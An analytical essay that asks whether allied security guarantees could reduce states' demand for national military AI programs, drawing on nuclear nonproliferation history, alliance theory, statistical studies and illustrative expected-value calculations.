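# Security Guarantees as a Substitute for National Military AI Programs

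## Security guarantees and the military motive for national AI programs

A security guarantee is a state's promise to defend another state against attack. During the Cold War the United States made such promises to West Germany, Japan and South Korea, among many others, and backed them with its nuclear weapons. All three had or later acquired the industry to build a bomb, but none did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) describes the American guarantees as "crucial in dissuading allies from pursuing their own nuclear programs". Many officials share that view. Scholars disagree over how much of the allies' restraint came from the guarantees and how much from American pressure or domestic politics.

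Several researchers have proposed that a group of states develop the most capable AI models together and stop developing them separately. Such a project would have mostly civilian aims, including safer systems, shared economic gains and a slower race. Members would get votes, a share of the returns and use of the models, but not protection against a hostile neighbour. A government that fears attack and expects AI to matter in war would therefore still have a reason to run its own program, whether or not it joined the project. If an ally's promise of protection removed that reason in the nuclear case, it might do so for AI.

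Here, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time and was trained with very large amounts of computing power. A national military AI program is a state's own effort to develop AI for its armed forces and intelligence services, including any frontier models it trains for that purpose. Such a program can exist without frontier models. For example, an army can use modest hardware to develop software that detects vehicles in drone footage, and few proposals for a joint project would prevent this.

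### Guarantees, assurances and the fears of allies

The best-known guarantee is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, under which NATO's members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary", so even this guarantee leaves members some choice about how to respond.

Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on an ally by threatening to respond on its behalf, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The American warheads in West Germany served this purpose because Soviet generals planning an invasion had to account for them from the first day.

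Diplomats also distinguish between positive assurances, which are promises to help a state that comes under attack, and negative assurances, which are promises not to attack or coerce a state. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave a positive assurance in 1968, when they declared that they would seek immediate help through the UN Security Council for any non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that faced nuclear aggression. Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine a negative assurance in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia broke its promise in 2014 by seizing Crimea. An alliance guarantee is a positive assurance, whereas most of the promises that writers on AI have proposed so far are negative ones.

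A security guarantee is credible to the extent that the protected state believes the guarantor would keep its promise. Charles de Gaulle doubted the American guarantee, and in 1961 he asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. Although France belonged to NATO, it had tested its first atomic bomb the year before and went on to build a nuclear force.

Allies have two persistent fears. One is abandonment, that the guarantor will not come to their defense. Britain and France experienced a form of abandonment during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington forced them to withdraw from Egypt. The other is entrapment, that the guarantor will drag them into a war. In December 1950, for example, British prime minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington after President Truman spoke publicly about using the atomic bomb in Korea. An ally that binds itself more closely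 to its guarantor is harder to abandon but easier to entrap.

### What members of a joint project would give up

A joint frontier project is a proposed program in which several states develop frontier models together and limit such work outside it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes one of the more concrete versions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would put in money, receive equity and votes, and ban all frontier training outside the project. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sketches a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

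A member mainly gives up the right to train its own frontier models, including any for its armed forces. Governments could not easily separate civilian from military work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A state that hands over its civilian frontier work therefore also loses much of the base for its military work.

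The founding members on Forethought's list are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Seven of the eight partners already have a defence treaty with the United States in force; the exception is New Zealand, to which the United States suspended its obligations in 1986. For most of these states, the question is therefore whether their existing guarantee is good enough to cover AI as well. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which has no such treaty and has more reason than most to fear an invasion, to make it easier for China to join.

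### Why states want programs of their own

The standard account of why governments want nuclear weapons is *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) by Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, which compares three explanations. The first is that a state builds the bomb for security, because it faces a foreign threat that it cannot meet in another way. The second is that the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists who want budgets, officers who want a new role for their service and politicians who want votes. The third is that norms and prestige shape the decision. A government may want the weapon as a symbol, as de Gaulle's France wanted a mark of great-power rank, or may renounce it for similar reasons.

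A guarantee addresses only the security motive. Sagan argued that American nuclear commitments to allies are a central tool against proliferation if threats drive it, but that they do little if laboratories or national pride drive it. He also worried that a doctrine of using nuclear weapons first on an ally's behalf would weaken the norm against having them.

All of these motives have counterparts in AI, and the security motive is clear. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns middle-sized economies that if they hold back from foreign AI, they may face rivals whose AI-enabled cyber operations make conventional defences obsolete. The paper's case for a joint project among such states also rests on sovereignty, democratic values, economic growth and technical innovation. If these states do rely on American or Chinese systems, the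 paper expects data theft, service cut-offs, foreign values inside the models and worse terms of trade. A promise to send troops or launch missiles if an ally is invaded addresses none of these risks, and the state making the promise may be the supplier the ally is worried about.

On prestige as a motive, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Barnhart's work on the American-Soviet space race, which Barnhart sees as a possible parallel to the US-China rivalry over AI.

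The economic motive fits Sagan's scheme badly. His domestic explanation concerns groups that profit from a weapons program, while AI promises income to the whole country, which no government expected of the bomb itself. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a report on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that states would have an economic incentive to race on automation even without any security threat. If that is right, a perfect security guarantee would leave much of the demand for national AI programs in place. A guarantee might still matter for a joint project, because the project can share out economic benefits itself and the military motive is the one it is least able to satisfy.

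There is also some evidence that existing guarantees have not removed the military motive for AI. France, Germany and Canada have been in NATO for decades, and researchers based in all three signed the *Blueprint*, which appeals to national security. This evidence is weak, because the researchers speak for themselves and not for their governments.

### Who has linked guarantees to AI

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published the full idea of promising to defend a state in return for its leaving frontier military AI to others. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them into early development, security risks and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Alliance protection has no category of its own. Under security strategy, her review covers arms races, mutual deterrence between rivals, and chip export controls.

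The substitution argument holds that an ally's protection reduces a state's demand for weapons of its own. The closest thing to a direct statement of it for AI is a two-sentence passage, apparently a reader's comment, on the copy of *The Coalition* (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong. The writer supposes that two leading powers want to keep AGI out of everyone else's hands, and suggests that each could do this with its own allies by promising to share the beneficial technologies and to use its AGI to defend them against the opposing camp. The writer did not develop the argument further. *The Coalition* itself is an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. It contrasts MIRI's proposal that states band together to defeat a threat with mutual defence pacts such as NATO, which are meant to deter one.

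Other writers have proposed negative assurances. Under Forethought's proposal, non-members that stop training frontier models would get cheap access to AI, trade, a share of equity and a commitment that the project's members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The proposal does not commit anyone to defending them against a third party. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss sovereignty guarantees, which would rely partly on chips that can prove how they have been used and block forbidden uses. A state might promise not to develop technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new non-nuclear weapons that threaten them. Aarne and Petrie note that the nuclear promise would protect states under another country's nuclear umbrella as well as nuclear powers, so it would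 preserve the force of an existing guarantee. They also think the promise would be extremely challenging to verify.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise its rivals not to "trample" them after gaining a decisive advantage through AI. One method would be to build systems that reliably refuse to help design "wonder weapons", though the paper treats reliable refusal as an unsolved technical problem. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers how reassurance and rewards, such as transparency or technology sharing, might persuade a state not to attack a rival's AGI program.

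Allies are usually offered access to technology. Belfield names advanced chips as a key incentive for joining his partnership. The Hoover Institution (2024) published a call for an AI agenda "designed for coalition intelligence and defense", which comes closer to shared protection. In South Korea, 권 (Kwon) wrote *앤스로픽 미토스, 美 전략자산으로 둔갑하나*, a news article on American limits to foreign use of Anthropic's most capable models. Kwon recalled that Washington kept its nuclear weapons and gave its allies a nuclear umbrella instead, and suggested that an "AI umbrella" may follow. However, the article describes permission to use a model rather than a promise of protection. Kwon also expects the restrictions to speed up other countries' plans for AI of their own.

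That expectation has some basis. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, and *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributed the shutdown to the US government rather than a technical or business problem. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding, before the July summit, which allies could use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. The European Commission was using one of those models that month and still negotiating for another, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

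Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from this dependence. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2026) argued that a country should secure reliable access to frontier AI but need not build it, even though a supplier can cut off access overnight. Leicht recommends several overlapping import deals and less capable domestic models in *Import Imperatives*, but concludes in *The Moonshot* that if the frontier really matters and America is volatile, a state that wants sovereignty would have to compete at the frontier itself. An article in Lawfare suggests a middle course for Europe called "AI latency", which means keeping the people, industry and institutions needed to build a good-enough model quickly if access ends. This resembles nuclear hedging, in which a state keeps the skills and materials to build a weapon quickly without building one.

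### Three claims to test

The historical claim, one of three behind the case for guarantees as a substitute, is that guarantees reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. In the simplest version, a state protected by an ally gains so much less safety from building its own bomb that the bomb is no longer worth its cost. But the United States often protected and threatened the same ally at once, as it did with West Germany and South Korea, so the pressure may explain restraint that is credited to the protection.

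Even if the historical claim about security guarantees is true, they might not have the same effect on AI programs. An ally across an ocean can deter an invasion with weapons it already has. But much of what armed forces want from AI is daily work, such as finding flaws in their own networks or sorting their own intelligence, and a threat of retaliation does not do that work.

Finally, someone must be able to give the guarantee credibly. The obvious candidate is the United States, but its existing guarantees are under pressure, partly because of its own "rhetoric, policies, and actions", in the words of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a US-led project, it would also hold the largest share of the technology that its allies had agreed not to develop. Those allies would have to trust it both to defend them and not to use that lead against them.

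## How an ally's protection can make a state's own weapons program less worthwhile

A government that fears attack can build up its own forces or find an ally. Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, argued that arms take money away from other uses, whereas an alliance requires a government to give up interests that conflict with the ally's. Both provoke opposition at home, and a government tends to choose whichever is politically easier. In the 1860s Austria and France both faced a rising Prussia, but they armed separately, although standard theories predict that they should have joined forces. They had fought each other in Italy as recently as 1859, and on Morrow's account each found arming politically easier than allying. Prussia defeated Austria and then France.

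A small state usually makes policy concessions to a larger ally, such as hosting its bases or giving it favorable economic terms, and in return it can spend less on its own forces. American defense secretaries have complained for decades that NATO's European members rely on American protection and spend too little on their own forces.

Even a well-protected state keeps some forces of its own, because its ally needs time to mobilize and might not come (DiGiuseppe and Poast 2016, *Arms versus Democratic Allies*). A state can reduce its conventional forces in part, for example by cutting its tank orders by a third. A nuclear program is harder to trim, because the state pays most of the cost before it has a usable weapon. Once an ally offers protection, the government therefore has to decide whether the whole program is still worth its cost.

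### A simple calculation

The following calculation is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a model from the literature. It uses six quantities:

- p is the chance of a serious attack during the period for which the government is planning.
- L is the loss that the attack would cause.
- d is the share of that loss that a national program would prevent.
- g is the share that the guarantor would prevent if it acted.
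- c is the guarantor's credibility in the protected state's eyes, as a probability between 0 and 1.
- K is the net cost of the program, after subtracting any benefits other than protection.

Without an ally, the program saves p·L·d on average, and the government should build it if that exceeds K. Suppose that p is 0.1, L is 1,000, d is 0.8, g is 0.9 and K is 30. The expected loss from an attack is 100. The program would save 80 of that at a cost of 30, so the government should build it.

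Now add a guarantor that would protect the state whether or not it builds. The guarantee already removes a share c·g of the expected loss, and the program can only reduce what remains. It pays when

p·L·d·(1 − c·g) > K

With these numbers, the program is worthwhile only if 80 × (1 − 0.9c) exceeds 30, which requires c to be below about 0.69. A government that thinks the guarantor has a 50 percent chance of acting should still build, because the program would save 44. If it thinks the chance is 80 percent, the program would save only 22.4, which is less than the 30 needed to justify it.

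A guarantor can also threaten to end its protection if the state builds. This is alliance coercion, and it forces the state to choose between the two kinds of protection. The program then pays when

p·L·(d − c·g) > K

Here the program is worthwhile only if 100 × (0.8 − 0.9c) exceeds 30, so credibility (c) must be below about 0.56. At a credibility of 0.6, the program is worth 36.8 if protection continues and 26 if it ends, so the threat to end protection determines whether the program is worthwhile.

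The difference between the two cases is p·L·c·g·(1 − d), the value the guarantee would still have for a state with its own weapons. A state that never believed in the guarantee has little to lose by forfeiting it. The threat to withdraw the guarantee is also weak if the program alone would prevent nearly all of the loss, because the guarantee would then add little protection.

The credibility needed to stop the program depends heavily on how much danger the state is in and what the program costs:

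| Case | Protection continues regardless | Protection ends if the state builds |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chance of attack doubles to 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Chance of attack halves to 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Program costs 10 instead of 30 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The allies in the most danger are therefore the hardest to satisfy, and they are also the riskiest for the guarantor to defend. A cheap program could also remain worthwhile despite a guarantee. If K fell below 8, the program would be worth building even if the guarantor were certain to act, because it would still prevent most of the tenth of the loss that the guarantor could not. An AI program that earned income might have a negative net cost, and it would then be worthwhile under any guarantee that continued whether or not the state built the program.

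These results depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the two protections work independently, so that the program prevents the same share of whatever loss the guarantor leaves. In practice, both may deter the same attacker in the same way. The program then adds less than the formula implies, and a weaker guarantee would be enough to make it not worthwhile. The two may also reinforce each other, as when a state's own forces hold off an attacker until the ally arrives, which makes the program worth more than the formula implies.

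The calculation also treats the chance of attack as fixed, although a weapons program may alarm rivals and make an attack more likely. It counts a deterred attack as a prevented loss. It assumes the government cares only about average losses, whereas a real government might pay far more than the average loss to avoid conquest. It also leaves out the domestic and prestige motives that Sagan described.

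Finally, the calculation assumes that the state gives up nothing for the guarantee and that the threat to withdraw it is certain. Morrow's argument suggests that the first assumption is wrong. A state that loses its protection also no longer has to make the concessions it agreed to in return, which weakens the threat. If the state only half believes the threat, the credibility needed to stop the program lies between the two figures in the table.

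### What makes a guarantee credible

Baillie (2018), in *When Can a Nuclear Security Guarantee Prevent Allied Proliferation*, treats American extended deterrence as a substitute for an ally's own nuclear weapons. She judges how good a substitute it is by whether the guarantor has the means to protect the ally, has shown resolve through troops and public statements, and has a wider strategy that fits the ally's interests. If the guarantor has the means but lacks both resolve and shared interests, she expects the ally to pursue a bomb. If it lacks only one of those two, she expects the ally to slow or pause its program. The calculation above leaves out this middle outcome because it treats the program as either worthwhile or not. A government that is unsure of c has good reason to pause, because pausing keeps the option of building without yet risking the alliance.

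An ally's protection usually starts with a treaty. DiGiuseppe and Poast draw on research suggesting that a defense pact ratified by a legislature is hard for later leaders to overturn, which may be why democracies tend to keep their alliance promises. But states can still evade treaties, as France did in 1938 when it argued its way out of its obligations to Czechoslovakia. Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, point out that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its post-1945 alliances, such as limits on the territory they cover.

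Troops on the ally's soil are supposed to close these loopholes. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked what the 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Red Army. He answered that "they can die", and in a way that would leave Washington no choice but to fight. Such a force, known as a tripwire, is too small to stop an attack but is meant to make a larger response more likely.

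Reiter and Poast doubt that a small tripwire force deters attack by committing its government to fight if its troops are killed. American deaths in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led to withdrawal rather than a wider war, and Roosevelt did not retaliate when attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men in October 1941. They also don't accept Berlin as a success, because archives opened since Schelling wrote show no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin that the garrison could have deterred. They put more weight on Korea, where, in their account, a substantial American force deterred the North from attacking in 1949 and the small one that remained in 1950 did not.

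A tripwire can raise only c, whereas a larger force also raises g, the share of the loss that the guarantor would prevent. If Reiter and Poast are right, an ally should care more about g. Their evidence is a handful of cases, and North Korea's decision to invade in 1950 had other causes, including Soviet and Chinese consent. Still, it is enough to suggest that small deployments are a poor way for a guarantor to keep its ally from arming.

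Shared planning and regular contact also matter. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group has given non-nuclear members a voice in nuclear policy since 1966, and joint exercises show an ally which forces would come and how quickly. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, found that an American alliance alone barely lowered a country's military spending, but that spending fell more when troops, visits or other signs of support accompanied the alliance. They also describe how, soon after President Trump announced an end to joint exercises with South Korea in June 2018, Seoul said it would build an aircraft carrier and raise its military spending by 10 percent.

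Distance lowers both g and c. Help that has to cross an ocean may arrive after the attacker has won, which lowers g. The guarantor would then have to drive an army out of conquered territory, which is harder than keeping it out, and it may decide to accept the loss instead, which lowers c. In a 2016 war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

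The guarantor's exposure to retaliation may be the hardest problem to solve. Until the Soviet Union could strike American cities, the United States could threaten nuclear war on behalf of Europe at little risk to itself. McCallion (2025) argues in *Grand Strategy* that once both sides could destroy each other, the balance of power abroad mattered less to American survival, and a president had less reason to risk Washington for Berlin. He works for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors fewer American commitments. He concludes that the United States should leave unnecessary guarantees now that its core allies could defend themselves, with nuclear weapons if need be, and so in effect accepts the programs that guarantees are meant to prevent.

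Doubt about a guarantee affects the ally more than the attacker, however. An attacker may hold back even if it thinks nuclear retaliation is unlikely, because the consequences would be catastrophic. An ally whose survival depends on the same promise wants much better odds. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary in the 1960s, later wrote that it took only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. A guarantee can therefore prevent war without persuading the ally to forgo its own weapons program.

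### When a firm guarantee causes trouble

More credibility may not always be better, although it has been in the discussion so far. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) explains that a commitment firm enough to ease the fear of abandonment increases the fear of entrapment.

A guarantor that is too ready to fight can endanger the state it protects. The guarantor's bases there may become targets in a war that began elsewhere. Suppose that the alliance raises the chance of attack in the worked example from 0.1 to 0.15, and that this extra risk disappears if the alliance ends. The credibility needed to stop the program rises from 0.69 to 0.83 if protection continues regardless of the program, and from 0.56 to 0.74 if the guarantor would withdraw in response to it. Such a government might want its own weapons partly so that it could leave the alliance safely.

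Snyder thought both fears were milder in a world with two dominant powers. The United States did not need West European armies to defend its own territory, but it had a strategic interest in keeping the Soviet Union out of Western Europe, so its allies could rely on that interest as well as on its promises. In the decade before 1914, with several great powers and shifting alliances, abandonment was a more serious risk, and allies had to support each other even when they would have preferred restraint.

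The guarantor worries that protection will make its ally reckless. Economists call this problem moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks because someone else bears part of the loss. Martin Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, an American conservative think tank, cites as an example Austria-Hungary in 1914, which made humiliating demands of Serbia because it counted on German support.

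Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, showed that the same effect can prevent wars. In their model, a challenger decides whether to threaten a state, which then either gives in or fights. An ally has promised to aid the state if it fights. This makes fighting more attractive, so the state resists in more cases. The challenger can foresee this and may decide not to make the threat.

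In an example with invented numbers, a state holds something worth 1 and a challenger demands half of it. In a war, the challenger would have a 30 percent chance of taking everything. The state expects to keep 0.5 if it gives in and 0.7, minus the damage from war, if it fights, so it fights if the damage would be less than 0.2. The challenger knows only that the damage would be between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely, so it expects resistance half the time. If it gains 0.5 when the state gives in and loses 0.2 on balance when the state fights, a threat gains it 0.15 on average, so it makes one. Now suppose an ally promises the state aid worth 0.15 in the event of war. The state will fight if the damage would be less than 0.35, which happens seven times in eight. A threat would now lose the challenger about 0.11 on average, so it makes none, and the ally never has to send the aid.

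This works only if the challenger would rather avoid war. If it expects to gain from fighting, a bolder defender does not deter it, and the aid makes war more likely. The danger of moral hazard therefore depends as much on the opponent as on the ally. Benson and his colleagues also assume that the promise of aid is fully credible, so they leave out the problem of credibility, which Baillie and McCallion consider central.

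Guarantors often respond to the risk by choosing their allies carefully or keeping their promises vague. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To Arm or to Ally*, argue that great powers offer alliances only to states whose interests closely match their own, and supply weapons only to relatively weak states that are unlikely to start a fight. A threatened state whose interests differ from the guarantor's may get no guarantee, even though it has one of the strongest motives to build its own program.

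A vague guarantee restrains an ally because the ally cannot be sure of support. Snyder noted that vagueness also gives the guarantor more bargaining power. But vagueness lowers c, and the guarantor's threat to withdraw only works if the ally values the protection it would lose. To stop a weapons program by coercion, the guarantor has to convince its ally that it would fight if the ally complied and leave if it did not. A binding treaty and a large garrison make the promise to fight more believable, but they also make the threat to leave less believable.

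### Starting a program to win a better guarantee

An ally can try to change the credibility of a guarantee, and one way is to begin work on a bomb. The calculation leaves this out because it treats credibility as something the ally can only observe. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) collects cases in which governments used their nuclear programs to bargain with Washington. Italian officials threatened to keep their civil nuclear program unrestricted to get more military help through NATO, and Japanese officials did the same to get Okinawa back. In the early 1970s South Korea tried to acquire the means to produce plutonium so that American troops would stay. In 2015 Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's uranium enrichment while seeking a formal defense treaty with the United States.

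Volpe argues that threatening to build a bomb to win concessions works best in the middle stages of a program. A state with little nuclear technology cannot make a convincing threat, while a state close to a bomb can, but has trouble persuading anyone that it would stop if it got what it wanted. He places the best bargaining position at roughly the point where a state can produce fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a weapon needs, and finds support for this in South Korea, Japan and North Korea. His later book on the subject, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), describes some states that won concessions from the superpowers in this way and many others that failed.

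The worked example shows why a government might start a program to get a stronger guarantee. At a credibility of 0.6, with a guarantor that would withdraw in response, finishing the program is a mistake because it is worth 26 and costs 30. But suppose that starting it costs only 5 and has an even chance of prompting new deployments that raise credibility to 0.8. The better guarantee would cut the expected loss from 46 to 28, so the attempt is worth 9 on average, more than it costs. The risk is that the guarantor withdraws instead. If the state could still finish its program, it would be only slightly worse off, with an expected loss of 20 and a cost of 30, or 50 in all, compared with 46 before. But if the guarantor also blocked the program, for example by cutting off supplies, the state would face the full expected loss of 100. Even a one in ten chance of that would lower the average value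 of the attempt by 5.4, to 3.6, which is less than the cost of starting.

How the guarantor responds depends partly on whether it can punish the ally. *Securing guarantees*, a doctoral dissertation by Phillips, argues that great powers threaten sanctions against states they can punish and offer stronger guarantees to those they cannot. If so, a guarantor is likely to threaten an ally that depends on it for trade or fuel, and to offer a stronger guarantee to a more self-sufficient one. This may give other allies a reason to become less dependent.

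The bargaining motive also makes the historical record harder to interpret. In June 1975 South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, told American journalists that his country would develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Baillie treats his program mainly as insurance against abandonment, whereas Volpe emphasizes the leverage it gave him. The same steps would serve both purposes, so Park may not have needed to choose between them. A protected state that starts a program may have stopped believing in its guarantee, or it may still value the guarantee and want more protection. If the guarantor then sends more troops and the program stops, protection and restraint appear together even though the program began before the extra troops were sent.

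## What statistics and surveys show about guarantees and nuclear weapons

A single case like South Korea's can rarely show whether a guarantee reduced a state's demand for the bomb, so researchers have compared many countries. They typically record, for each year since 1945, whether a state had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally and whether it moved toward a bomb. They then check whether protected states moved toward a bomb less often than unprotected states with similar industry and enemies.

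Much of this work builds on Singh and Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) and Jo and Gartzke's *The Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007). Singh and Way divided the path to a bomb into stages. A state explores nuclear weapons when its leaders authorize work on the option or link nuclear research to a defense agency. It pursues them when senior ministers decide to build, or when engineers begin work that has no civilian use. It acquires them when it first tests or assembles a weapon.

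Early studies disagreed about whether guarantees reduce proliferation. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, note that some found less proliferation among states in a defense pact with a nuclear power, while others found no effect. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, used better data on which states had nuclear guarantees and examined why the earlier studies had reached different results. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to proliferate, and supported this with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. Gartzke and Kroenig describe the relationship as robust for exploring, pursuing and acquiring weapons alike. Reiter (2013), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, likewise argues that an ally's protection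 can weaken the incentive to seek a bomb.

This is the best statistical support for the substitution argument. But statistical significance means only that chance alone would seldom produce such a result. It does not show that the effect is large or that the guarantees caused the restraint.

### Few cases, and disputed ones

Few states have sought nuclear weapons. The Middlebury Institute published a count by Bleek in which 31 states at least explored a weapons program, 16 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. At least four of those 10 (Britain, France, China and North Korea) had a treaty with a nuclear-armed ally when they tested their first weapon.

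How a researcher classifies a few such cases can reverse a result. Suppose, with invented totals, that 40 of 160 states had a nuclear-armed ally and that these four were the only ones of the 40 to build a bomb. Then 10 percent of the protected states and 5 percent of the others acquired nuclear weapons, so guarantees would seem to make proliferation more likely. But the Soviet Union had withdrawn its advisers from China four years before the Chinese test, and China never publicly promised North Korea nuclear protection. If a researcher counts both as unprotected, the shares become 5.3 percent and 6.6 percent, and guarantees seem to make proliferation slightly less likely. Real studies use finer methods, but they depend on the same few states.

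Having few cases makes an estimate imprecise but does not bias it in a particular direction. It also means that a statistically significant result probably overstates the effect, because a small estimate would not have passed the test.

Results also depend on which stage of proliferation a study measures. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha 2017) examines Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which each went some way toward nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite an American guarantee. None of them acquired the weapons, so all three count in favor of guarantees in a study of acquisition, but they may count against guarantees if a study measures exploration.

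Researchers also disagree about what to count as a guarantee. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, criticizes earlier studies for using formal defense pacts as a stand-in for guarantees. The standard data on such pacts leave out the American treaty with South Korea, because the Korean War never formally ended. Some studies also count pacts the United States made with Latin American states in 1945, which would not have involved nuclear protection.

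These errors probably make guarantees look more effective than they are. Leaving out South Korea's treaty removes a protected state that tried to get a bomb, while including the Latin American pacts adds many that never wanted one. Random errors would instead make guarantees look weaker than they are, by blurring the difference between protected and unprotected states. Bleek and Lorber's improved data should reduce this problem, although any single measure still treats the American promise to Estonia as equal to the one to Britain.

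### Who gets a guarantee, and what comes with it

According to Blankenship's (2020) study of how the United States gets its allies to spend more on defense, American troops and other assurances often go to the allies that need them most, either because they doubt the United States or because they feel seriously threatened. These allies also have the strongest reasons to want nuclear weapons.

This can hide a real effect of guarantees. Imagine 100 states, 20 of which face a serious threat. A guarantor protects 15 of the threatened states and 5 of the safe ones. No safe state seeks a bomb, but 2 of the 5 threatened states without protection do, as do 3 of the 15 with it. The guarantee cuts the share of threatened states that seek a bomb from 40 percent to 20 percent. Yet 15 percent of all protected states seek one, compared with 2.5 percent of unprotected states.

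Researchers try to account for the danger each state faces by comparing states with similar rivals and similar histories of conflict. If their measures miss part of that danger, they will underestimate the benefit of guarantees. Bleek and Lorber found a benefit anyway, which makes their conclusion somewhat easier to believe.

Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of guarantees. If great powers ally mainly with states whose interests match their own, as Yarhi-Milo and colleagues argue, those states may have wanted their own nuclear weapons less to begin with. A government that rejects nuclear weapons for domestic reasons may also want an alliance because it needs some other protection. In both cases, the estimated effect of the guarantee would include restraint that had a different cause.

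Guarantors do not appear to have concentrated the nuclear weapons they stationed abroad in the allies most likely to build a bomb. Doing so would have hidden more of the effect of guarantees. Fuhrmann and Sechser, whose study Gartzke and Kroenig summarize, found that states placed weapons on foreign soil to protect allies and to extend the reach of their own forces, and that the pattern did not fit a policy of preventing proliferation.

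Pressure probably matters more to whether guarantees can substitute for national programs. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that a guarantor may also need to threaten its ally with abandonment. Datasets can record alliances but will miss many private threats, so statistical studies may overstate what a promise achieves alone. Their estimates may still be right for alliances as a whole, threats included. But if a group of states offered protection in return for restraint on AI and was unwilling to withdraw that protection, it should not expect the full effect that the nuclear studies found.

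Phillips argues that the credibility of guarantees affects nuclear programs and is also affected by them. If a program leads the guarantor to strengthen its promise, strong guarantees and weapons programs will appear together in the data, and guarantees will look less effective than they are. If guarantors abandon allies that refuse to end their programs, those allies will appear as unprotected states with weapons, and guarantees will look more effective than they are.

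Most statistical work assumes that the same factors drove proliferation throughout the nuclear age, but Kaplow questions this in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024). In 1955 a West European state could build its own bomb without breaking a treaty, unless it had accepted a special restriction, as West Germany had. By 1995 nearly every state had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a state without a security guarantee also faced inspections and possible sanctions. An average over both periods may describe neither well, and it is hard to say whether it overstates or understates the effect of guarantees.

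### Experiments with public opinion

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher decides at random who hears that a guarantee is strong. In April and May 2021, Sukin asked 1,233 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had attacked a NATO member. The attack was nuclear in some versions and conventional in others. Most respondents then read an assessment, attributed to British military officials, that called an American response either very likely or very unlikely and described it as either nuclear or conventional. A control group read nothing about the likelihood of an American response.

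Sukin then asked whether respondents approved of further investment in Britain's nuclear weapons. If an ally's protection replaces a state's own weapons, people who expected American help should have been less likely to approve.

| American response described | Approved of more nuclear investment |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, very likely | 36% |
| Nuclear, very unlikely | 33% |
| Conventional, very likely | 30% |
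| Conventional, very unlikely | about 37% |

Sukin reports the first three figures, and her regression estimates imply the fourth. She finds little evidence of substitution and concludes that credible nuclear guarantees can backfire by making an ally want more weapons of its own. In her explanation, an ally may fear that its guarantor will be too quick to escalate. The usual fear of entrapment is about being drawn into a guarantor's distant quarrel, but here the war would concern the ally's own security. The guarantor might escalate too readily because the fighting would happen on or near the ally's territory and hurt the guarantor less, and because it might want to impress its other allies by acting tough. An ally with its own arsenal would have more influence over what the guarantor did, and some British ministers in the 1950s wanted a hydrogen bomb partly for that reason.

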